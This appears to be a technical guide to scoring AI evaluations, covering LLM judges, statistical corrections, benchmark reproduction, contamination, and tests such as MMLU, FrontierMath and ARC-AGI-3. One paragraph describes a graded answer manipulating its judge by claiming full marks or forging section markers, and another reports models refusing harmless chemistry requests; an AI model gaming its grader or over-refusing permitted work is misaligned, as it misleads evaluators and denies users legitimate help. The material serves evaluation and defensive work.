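With some of Anthropic's models, Inspect can have a different model answer when a safety filter declines a request. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer in place of Claude Fable 5. The score would still be listed as Fable's, although Opus gave some of the answers. Inspect logs every handover, so an evaluator can report how many there were.

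### Using a language model as the judge

To grade free-text answers like those in SimpleQA, Inspect gives a language model (the LLM judge) the question, the answer, a criterion, and instructions to reason first and end with a grade. The criterion comes from the item's target, for example "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France". If the author leaves the target empty, the criterion in the default prompt is blank.

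A longer criterion is usually called a rubric. A rubric for a history question might have separate yes-or-no questions on whether the answer names the treaty, gives the right decade and explains one consequence. Checking these is easier than giving a mark out of ten. *BenGER* (2026), which tested models on German law, found that its judge agreed with human markers most on the parts of the rubric with structured criteria, and least on presentation and form.

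Judges do best when given the correct answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-5 compared each model's answer with the official one. Its verdict matched a simple rule's on 99.31% of 70,431 runs. But these were only the runs where the rule could find a final answer, about three quarters of the runs on questions with whole-number answers, so they probably underrepresent the awkwardly worded answers that are the reason for using a judge.

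The judge doesn't need to be large to compare a response with a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found near-human agreement even from Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

A model's answer can also interfere with its own grading, for example by saying "this deserves full marks" or by imitating the marker that ends the answer section. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes several defences. By default, Inspect reads only the last grade in the judge's reply, and it adds a random code to the markers around each part of the prompt. Inspect creates the code after the model has answered, so a forged marker won't contain it. A persuasive answer may still mislead the judge.

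Judges' verdicts also vary randomly, mostly in borderline cases. They can vary even at a temperature of zero, because the random codes make each default prompt slightly different.

Using a panel of judges can reduce scoring errors, but it helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. In Inspect, an item gets the grade that more than half of the panel gives it, or no score if no grade has a majority. If three judges each made independent errors on 10% of answers, their majority would be wrong on only 2.8%. Real judges' errors often overlap, however. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined a sample of one judge's high-confidence errors. On one set of dialogues, all five judges in the comparison had made every one of the sampled errors.

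### Checking a judge against people

To check how good a judge is, the evaluator needs people to mark some of the same answers without seeing its grades. At least two people should mark each answer, because their disagreements show how much agreement is realistic. The answers they mark should include some from the models under test. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could replace an expert in grading legal solutions written by people, but failed on solutions written by language models.

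The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and the person give the same mark. It can be misleading. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer will agree with a perfect human marker 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human markers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other. The automated judge had kappas of 0.69 and 0.64 with them, which is good but lower than the agreement between the two people. Its most common mistake was to accept answers that the markers had rejected.

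Kappa still doesn't indicate whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so the evaluator should publish the counts behind it. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, did this for GPT-4o's answers:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Raw agreement is 88.3%, and kappa is about 0.74. But the human markers accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge only 62.1%, so the automatic score was almost 10 points too low. The judge rejected some answers as incomplete that the human markers thought were good enough.

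A judge may also be biased by features of the answer, such as its length. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) proposed a statistical model to detect this. It estimates how marks depend on who is grading, which AI model wrote the answer and features such as length. An evaluator could then see whether a judge rewards length more than people do.

### Correcting the judge's score

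If the evaluator knows how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers, they can correct the overall score. Let s be the share of right answers that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (its false-positive rate). Then:

judge's score = s × true score + f × (1 − true score)

true score = (judge's score − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a model's true score is 10%, its measured score will be 0.95 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 18.5%. If its true score is 60%, its measured score will be 61%. The weaker model gains far more because it has more wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake. This shrinks the measured gap between the two models from 50 points to 42.5.

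The judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out when a model's true score is 66.7%. Above that, the judge's score is too low. For example, a model with a true score of 90% would get 86.5%.

The correction depends on good estimates of s and f. If the judge's reported score is 18.5% and f is really 5% instead of 10%, the true score would be 15%. If f is really 15%, the true score would be 4.4%. A small error in f can therefore change the corrected score a lot for a model that gets most items wrong.

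In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge that accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The 95% confidence intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels of accuracy. When they used 200 human-marked answers to correct the score, the new intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

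The correction still works if the new test is harder than the one used to estimate s and f, as long as the judge treats right and wrong answers as before. The *BenGER* result gives reason to doubt that it always does. If a judge is more lenient with one model's style than another's, a shared correction can leave the models in the wrong order. Estimating s and f separately for each model is safer when the budget allows.

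### When people should do the marking themselves

The correction needs human marks, so the evaluator could skip the judge and estimate the model's score from those marks alone. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) examines when a judge is worth using as well. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, producing 413,562 judgments across 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The judges saw the question, the options and the chosen answer, but not the answer key.

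With the judge, only 6 of the 56 pairs would have needed fewer human marks to reach the same precision. None of the 6 was on MMMU-Pro, where questions include images. GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of the right answers on that benchmark, but also 40.2% of the wrong ones.

A judge can be accurate overall and still not be worth using. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly, but about 80.5% of those answers were right, so marking every answer correct would have been nearly as accurate. Using Sonnet as the judge would have required four times as many human marks as not using it.

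Choi and colleagues derived a formula for the saving, where θ is the true score:

saving = θ(1 − θ)(s − f)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f))]²

A saving above 1 means that using the judge reduces the number of human marks needed. A judge with s = 95% and f = 10% gives a saving of about 2.8 for a middling model with a true score of 60%. For a weak model with a true score of 10%, the saving is only 0.76, so using the same judge is wasteful.

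The formula favours judges because it assumes unlimited free judgments and an ideal mix of right and wrong answers for people to mark. But these judges had no reference answers, which make marking much easier. Lee and colleagues also found that the result depends on the task. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, beat human marking alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another test of model replies.

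For the evaluations in its own collection, UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends starting with 50–100 answers marked by people or a stronger judge, and collecting more if the results are too uncertain. This is a sensible start, but the sample can be too small. If a model gets 90% of 100 items right, only ten of the marked answers are wrong, which is too few to estimate f well.

### Reproducing a published benchmark

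Inspect Evals has a different problem. Most of its evaluations are adapted from other people's benchmarks, and a volunteer who rewrites one for Inspect may change a prompt or scoring rule without noticing. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers tried to catch such changes during the project's first eight months.

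Volunteers worked in five-week groups and had to write a plan for each benchmark before any code. They checked one another's work in pairs, and automated tests checked the basic functions. The maintainers also read logs by hand to make sure that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks, because a tool that always fails would otherwise look like a lack of ability in the model. Another useful check in UK AISI's guidelines is a "gold" solver, which submits the known right answers. If it doesn't get full marks, something is wrong with the items or the scorer.

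The main test was whether a leading model's score on the new version came within 5% of the original score. Larger differences were fairly common, often because details such as the temperature or the exact version of the service used hadn't been published.

This test was weaker than it sounds because volunteers often couldn't afford to run the full benchmark. Instead, they ran a random 10–20% of the items or $100 worth. If a model scores 60% on a 500-item benchmark, a faithful copy tested on 50 of those items would miss the original score by more than 5 percentage points nearly half the time, just by chance. A faulty copy could also land within the limit by chance.

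Agent benchmarks were even harder. They often have few tasks, and a model may fail all of them, in which case a matching score of zero proves little. The maintainers required volunteers to read the logs for obvious, fixable faults. Abbas and colleagues also complained of buggy original code, private test sets they couldn't access, and having to repeat manual tests after every update.

Even an exact copy of a benchmark includes the original's mistakes. If the published answer key has errors, correcting them may change the score, so the maintainers have to choose between a better test and one whose scores can be compared with the original's. It helps that UK AISI asks contributors to record the original results beside the new ones and to explain any departure from the original method.

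According to UK AISI's *Technical Contribution Guide*, the project no longer accepts code for new evaluations, but people who have already built one can apply to add it to a register. The maintainers now use AI agents for some checks, including reviewing agents' transcripts.

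## Scoring knowledge

A knowledge test measures which facts a model can recall or recognise. The best-known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which dates from 2020 and has four-option questions in 57 subjects. One question is how glucose gets into muscle cells, and the correct option is "via protein transporters called GLUT4". Choosing an option can also take some reasoning, and it is unclear whether knowledge and reasoning are separate traits in a model.

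### Reading probabilities or reading an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator can therefore score a multiple-choice question by checking which of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability, without having the model write anything. The other method is to have the model write an answer and then mark it.

The two methods can disagree. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", which isn't one of the options. If the right letter is the most likely of the four, the first method marks the model correct, but the second doesn't. The first method is more lenient towards weak models because it considers only the four options.

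A third method leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities of their full texts. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, its total is 0.25. Another with six tokens at 0.7 each has a total of only 0.12, although each of its tokens is more probable. Evaluators usually correct for length, which here would change which option counts as the model's answer.

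Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?* recommends the third method for models early in training, which haven't yet learned to handle lettered options, and written answers for finished models. Written answers are often the only method available, since most companies that sell access to a model don't reveal its probabilities.

The evaluator can also drop the options and ask how glucose gets into muscle cells. This makes lucky guesses rare, but a person or a program has to judge the answers.

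### One model, three MMLU scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in the paper that introduced it. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while the paper's authors had adapted the benchmark's original code. Hugging Face ran several models through both, and through Stanford's HELM. These are four of the results:

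| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model produce a letter. The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each with its letter in front. The prompts also differed a little, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference. For example, the harness left out the line that named the subject.

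LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B under the first two methods and lost to it under the third. No fixed adjustment could convert one set of scores into another, because the harness lowered the strong models' scores and raised the weakest model's score. The gap between LLaMA-65B and GPT-NeoX-20B was 38 points in HELM and less than 16 in the harness.

The harness's developers then rewrote its MMLU test to match the original. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) describes how Stanford's team reran MMLU on the major models a year later. The team gave every model the same five worked examples per subject, required it to answer with a letter, and published all the prompts and answers. It still had to use different prompts for Claude than for the other models.

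### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows nothing will get about 25% on a four-option test. The usual correction puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On questions with four options, an accuracy of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / 75, or 20%, after correcting for guessing. GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy of 25.6% in HELM becomes 0.8%, so the model showed almost no knowledge of the 57 subjects.

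With ten options, the same 40% would become 33%. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has up to ten options per question. The correction can confuse people who don't know about it. *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, reports a measured score of 18.61% for Llama-2-7B on MMLU-Pro, while the leaderboard showed 9.57%. These are almost certainly the same result before and after the correction, since (18.61 − 10) / 90 is 9.57%.

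If every question in a test has the same number of options, the correction doesn't change how the models rank. It matters when averaging or comparing scores from tests with different chance levels. Scale AI's *SciPredict*, which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, has multiple-choice, written and numerical answers, and reports accuracy separately for each.

The formula also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If a model knows 20% of the answers and can narrow each of the others down to two options, it will score about 60%, which the formula corrects to 47%. This overstates what the model knows outright, although ruling out two wrong options does take some knowledge.

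### When a model doesn't answer

If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, as they do by default in Inspect, a model should always guess. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right, while model B gets 45 right, gets 10 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 45. A has the higher accuracy, but many users would prefer B because less than a fifth of its answers are wrong, compared with half of A's.

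A test can reward B's caution by taking marks off for wrong answers. If the penalty is one mark, A scores 0 and B scores 35. More generally, if p is the chance that an answer is right and w is the penalty, the expected gain from answering is p − w(1 − p). Answering pays only when:

p > w / (1 + w)

If a correct answer earns one mark and a blank earns none, a one-mark penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence. A three-mark penalty raises that threshold to 75%. A blind guess among four options gains nothing on average if the penalty is a third of a mark. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, used the same approach until 2016, deducting a quarter of a mark for wrong answers to questions with five options.

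The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the answer would do, so a medical service would set a higher one than a pub quiz. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers is therefore best, because readers can then apply their own penalty. The prompt also has to state the scoring rule, because the model needs it to work out when not answering would score better than guessing. Even then, the score partly depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

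Refusals also need a separate count, particularly in chemistry. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) includes a test of which chemical synthesis requests a model refuses. Many models either refused a lot of harmless requests or helped with controlled substances, and the results depended partly on how the question represented the molecule.

### Wrong answers in the key

Some MMLU questions are ambiguous, some refer to missing documents, and some have the wrong answer in the key. MMLU-Redux, a cleaned version, came out in 2024. Such faults are common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found documented quality problems in 40, including mislabelled answers, ambiguity and leaked items.

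Errors in the answer key limit the highest score a model can get. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 95%. These errors also distort comparisons between models near the top. Suppose two models score 90% and 94%, and both are marked wrong on every question with a faulty key. The second model appears to make 40% fewer mistakes (6 per hundred questions instead of 10). But five of each model's apparent mistakes are due to the key, so the second model actually makes 80% fewer (1 instead of 5).

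A score above the ceiling is suspicious because the model must have matched some of the key's wrong answers. It may have learned the same misconception as the question writer, or it may have had access to the key.

The harder a test's questions are, the harder it is to check them for mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from experts in many fields, and Open Evals points out that non-experts find it almost impossible to check tests at this level. Outside reviewers have disputed some of HLE's answers, particularly in chemistry and biology. Benchmarks of advanced mathematics have had similar problems.

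Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, but the models' answers can show which ones to check first. Strong models do better than weak ones on a sound question. If weak models do better, or the best models all agree on an answer that differs from the key, an expert should review the question. It shouldn't be deleted automatically, because deleting every question that strong models fail would also remove the hardest good ones.

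This check needs results for individual questions, which evaluators rarely publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should, and introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers that 444 models gave to over 160,000 questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond in late 2026

GPQA consists of questions in biology, chemistry and physics that doctoral students in the right field can answer and other people mostly can't. Diamond is its most popular subset. GPQA Diamond and HLE were standard tests for new models until recently, but both are losing that role. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists them as legacy evaluations, along with MMLU-Pro, and its current index uses HLE-Diamond instead. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, lists the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch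 graphs for GPT-6.2, and neither HLE nor GPQA Diamond is among them.

HLE scores from different sources have always been hard to compare. One reason, according to Open Evals, is that people mark the answers with different LLM judges. Scores also depend on how the token budget is used. In the AISI study of inference compute, splitting the same number of tokens among several shorter runs raised HLE scores considerably.

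Internet access changes what the score means even more. If a model can look things up, its score measures how well it searches more than what it knows.

### Finding test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included items from the test. If a model has memorised 20% of the questions and can answer 60% of the others, it will score 68%. In the extreme case, training a model directly on the test gives it nearly perfect marks.

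Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. One method is to hide part of a test question and ask the model to fill it in. A model that has never seen the question should seldom reproduce the exact wording of a missing option. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude reproduced missing options with unnaturally high accuracy on knowledge benchmarks. Such a result is strong evidence of contamination, but a model that doesn't reproduce the wording could still have learned the answers from a paraphrase or a translation.

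Another method is to compare a model's results on questions published before and after its training ended. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, allows this because it records when each problem appeared. A lower score on the new questions may mean contamination, but those questions may also be harder. Suppose a model gets 80% on the old set and 65% on the new one. If an older model, trained before either set existed, gets 50% and 48%, difficulty probably explains only about 2 points of the 15-point drop.

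Questions that are new to today's models may be in the training data of later ones. SciPredict uses only papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, so models trained before then could not have learned from them. A model trained in 2026 could have been trained on all of them.

A benchmark's source material can leak into training data even if its questions don't. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 medicinal chemistry problems drawn from 117 papers and patents. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit. According to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it can't rule out that the models had already seen those sources. Infobae also reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules but only about half for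 choosing compounds and predicting their properties. Widespread memorisation of the measurements should have raised those last two scores, so it probably didn't happen, though some leakage could still have helped.

### What private questions solve, and what they cost

Keeping the questions private is the most direct protection against contamination, and Scale AI does this with DualChem, the chemistry test it announced in October 2026. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and many concern knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Experts chose the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models and told FedScoop that they were typically about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%.

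The questions have never left Scale and its government partner, so models can't have memorised them, and contamination is unlikely to have inflated these scores. But outsiders can't tell whether the 33% that the best models missed reflects gaps in their knowledge or errors in the answer key. Refusals probably account for only a small part of it. Scale found that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, though this finding isn't independent, because Scale also wrote the test.

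A private benchmark also becomes less private with use, because testing a model through its developer's own service sends the developer the questions, though not the answers. Open Evals notes that OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, which was supposed to be private.

The owner of a private test can make it easier to check without publishing it in full. It could let independent chemists check a random sample of the answer key under a confidentiality agreement, publish a few dozen questions that it no longer uses, and release each model's marks question by question without the text. Outsiders could then at least look for questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass.

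### When a test stops telling models apart

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the highest score that seems possible, and so close together that the benchmark can no longer separate them. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gave saturation as a reason for replacing the leaderboard's tests, since models had reached baseline human performance on MMLU and HellaSwag. Akhtar and colleagues don't use human performance as the threshold, because a test can still separate models that score above it. They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models score close together but well below the highest score that seems possible.

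Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap. If the two scores are s₁ and s₅ and the test has n questions:

uncertainty = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−(gap / uncertainty)²)

The saturation index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as high. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the uncertainty is 9.5 points and the index is 0.84. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

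The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. With n, the index in the example would fall from 0.84 to 0.03. When they made this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

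The index also can't distinguish a saturated test from one where the top models have stalled at similar low scores. If the best model scored 30% and the fifth 26%, the index would be 0.92, higher than for the pair at 92% and 88%, even though the test would still have plenty of room for improvement.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Saturation was high in 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those over five, though this trend wasn't statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula includes test size (n). Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

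Keeping the test private did not prevent saturation either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to settle the matter. Privacy probably has a limited effect because it stops models from memorising the answers but not from learning the subject. If the questions are sound and the models have learned the subject, saturation is good news, and the evaluator needs a harder test.

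The difficult tasks in an old benchmark can sometimes serve as a harder test. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about the models. Some difficult tasks still separated the models, and recent progress was concentrated in those tasks. An average over all the tasks would understate that progress because it includes questions that every model now gets right, so an evaluator should report the difficult tasks separately.

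## Scoring reasoning

A reasoning test measures how well a model can work out answers it doesn't already know. The score is hard to interpret because reasoning isn't the only way to reach a right answer. A model that gives 5,050 as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 may have worked it out, or may have memorised it because the sum is famous. A model can also exploit a pattern in the test. If half the answers in a set of puzzles are 1, a model that always guesses 1 will score 50% without understanding any of the puzzles.

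To rule out memory and guesswork, evaluators can alter known problems, write new ones and keep them private, or place the model in an unfamiliar environment where it has to discover the rules.

### Altering known problems

The numbers are the easiest thing to change. If the sum runs to 137 instead of 100, the answer is 9,453, and a model that has only memorised 5,050 will fail. This change won't expose a model that has memorised the formula n(n + 1)/2, because the formula works for the new numbers too.

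Changing a condition in a well-known problem can help show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or recalled it. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host instead picks one of the other two doors at random and it happens to have nothing behind it, switching wins only half the time. A model that answers "two thirds" to this version has probably recognised the puzzle and missed the change.

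A model may score lower on the altered problems partly because they are harder, for example if bigger numbers need longer arithmetic, and not only because it memorised the originals. An evaluator can estimate the effect of difficulty by giving both versions to people who have seen neither. Someone also has to check every new answer, since a small change can make a problem ambiguous or impossible.

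### New problems and new environments

A textbook method may solve even a new problem that its author keeps private. To test whether a model can devise a method, the author has to find a problem that no standard method solves, and few people will be able to check the author's answer to it.

In an unfamiliar environment, such as a game without instructions, the model also has to decide what information to gather. Developers who know the format can train models on similar games, so the environment doesn't stay unfamiliar for long. A low score can also have causes other than weak reasoning, such as trouble reading the screen or remembering earlier moves.

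### Checking the answer or the argument

Most reasoning tests check only the final answer, which takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. But this gives full marks for bad reasoning that happens to work. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. More realistically, a model might compute the first ten cases of a problem, spot a pattern and submit the formula without proving it. Asking for a long, unusual number makes lucky guesses rare, but a model can still get the number from an unproven formula.

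A machine-checked proof rules out nearly all faulty steps. The model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software checks that each line follows from the earlier ones. The software can't check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to read the statement. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into an easy or different one. The check also doesn't show whether the model devised the proof, remembered it or found it after thousands of failed attempts.

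When a model writes a proof in ordinary language, a marker can follow the argument and give credit for a good attempt with a slip at the end. But marking takes expert time, and markers can overlook a gap in a fluent proof. An LLM judge is cheaper, but its marks need checking against human marks, as with any free-text answer. Even a flawless proof may not reflect how the model found the answer.

A reasonable compromise is to score final answers automatically and have an expert read a sample of the correct ones. If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and 3 of the 20 solutions the expert reads depend on a faulty step, the model reached about 68 of its 80 correct answers through sound reasoning. This estimate is rough because the expert read only 20 solutions, but it is more informative than the 80% score alone.

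### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original, mostly unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. It belongs to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, by Epoch AI, the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

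In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. The model can run Python code while it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The model is prompted to explain its reasoning before submitting, but the explanation is not scored, so a correct answer reached through a faulty argument still scores the point.

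Most accounts give about 5% as the best score at the July 2025 launch, but Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. The difference is less than one problem, since 6.3% is 3 of the 48 problems then private.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20, so comparing scores on the two groups gives a check for leaks. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 held-back problems (50%) and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see (18%). A leak would normally produce a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that nothing leaked, but it is good evidence that leaks didn't produce GPT-5.2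 Pro's record, and later models need the same check.

The answer key was a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found an error in the marking of one Tier 4 problem and in the wording of another. By May, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June and put the share with errors at 42%. It corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 are private.

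In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. It must have solved 40 of the 41 private problems to get that score. QbitAI also reported that Astra went on to solve the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

### Comparing scores across the correction

The rise from 6.3% to 97.6% reflects changes in both the models and the test, since only 31 of the original 50 problems are the same in both versions. To estimate roughly how much the correction could explain, suppose o4-mini's three successes were all on unchanged problems and it would also have solved all 12 corrected ones. It would then have 15 of 41, or 37%. Even this assumption, which is far too generous to o4-mini, leaves about 60 points to be explained by better models and any changes in how Epoch or OpenAI ran them.

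The best way to compare old and new models is to run both on the corrected set under the same settings. If that is too expensive, an evaluator can compare their results on the 31 unchanged problems, but this requires the marks for each problem. Rankings are safer to carry over than scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company's blog post, reported that the correction raised scores for all models but left the rankings largely unchanged.

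Small gaps on the corrected set mean little, because one problem is worth 2.4 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed figures in its launch post for Astra. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, so they are probably Tier 4 scores. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup and the run.

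### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, has tried to design benchmarks on which memorised knowledge is less useful. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

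ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The model gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do, which object it controls and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games that rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no words, numbers or cultural symbols. To rule out lucky play, the developers required that a program making up to a million random moves fail to beat any level after the easy first one. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

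Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that the average person can solve them all. In a post discussed below, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people:

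level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

The human figure for each level is the number of moves taken by a middling performer among those who completed it. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights run from 1 to 5. Suppose the human figure is 10 moves on every level, and a model finishes level 1 in 10 moves and levels 2 and 3 in 20 moves each, but never finishes level 4. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 25%, 0% and 0%. Its score for the game is (100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 25) / 15, or 15%, even though it finished three of the five levels. Beating the human figure earns a small bonus, which can offset a slow level but not an unfinished one.

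The foundation has changed these rules. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten players, and there was no bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% under those rules, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A later version of the foundation's paper lists it at 0.50%, ahead of Gemini. Differences this small hardly matter in themselves, but scores from the two versions of the rules aren't directly comparable.

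It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games still are. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, and compares the result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

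Papers also disagree about whether the games test reasoning or perception. The foundation's paper argues that perception is not the limit, because software from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. But that software let the model run code to sort through its past observations, which could have helped it perceive the grid as well as plan. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3. If that is right, a low score is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

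### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The harness, the code that connects the model to the game, can matter more than either. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI criticised the official harness for discarding a model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

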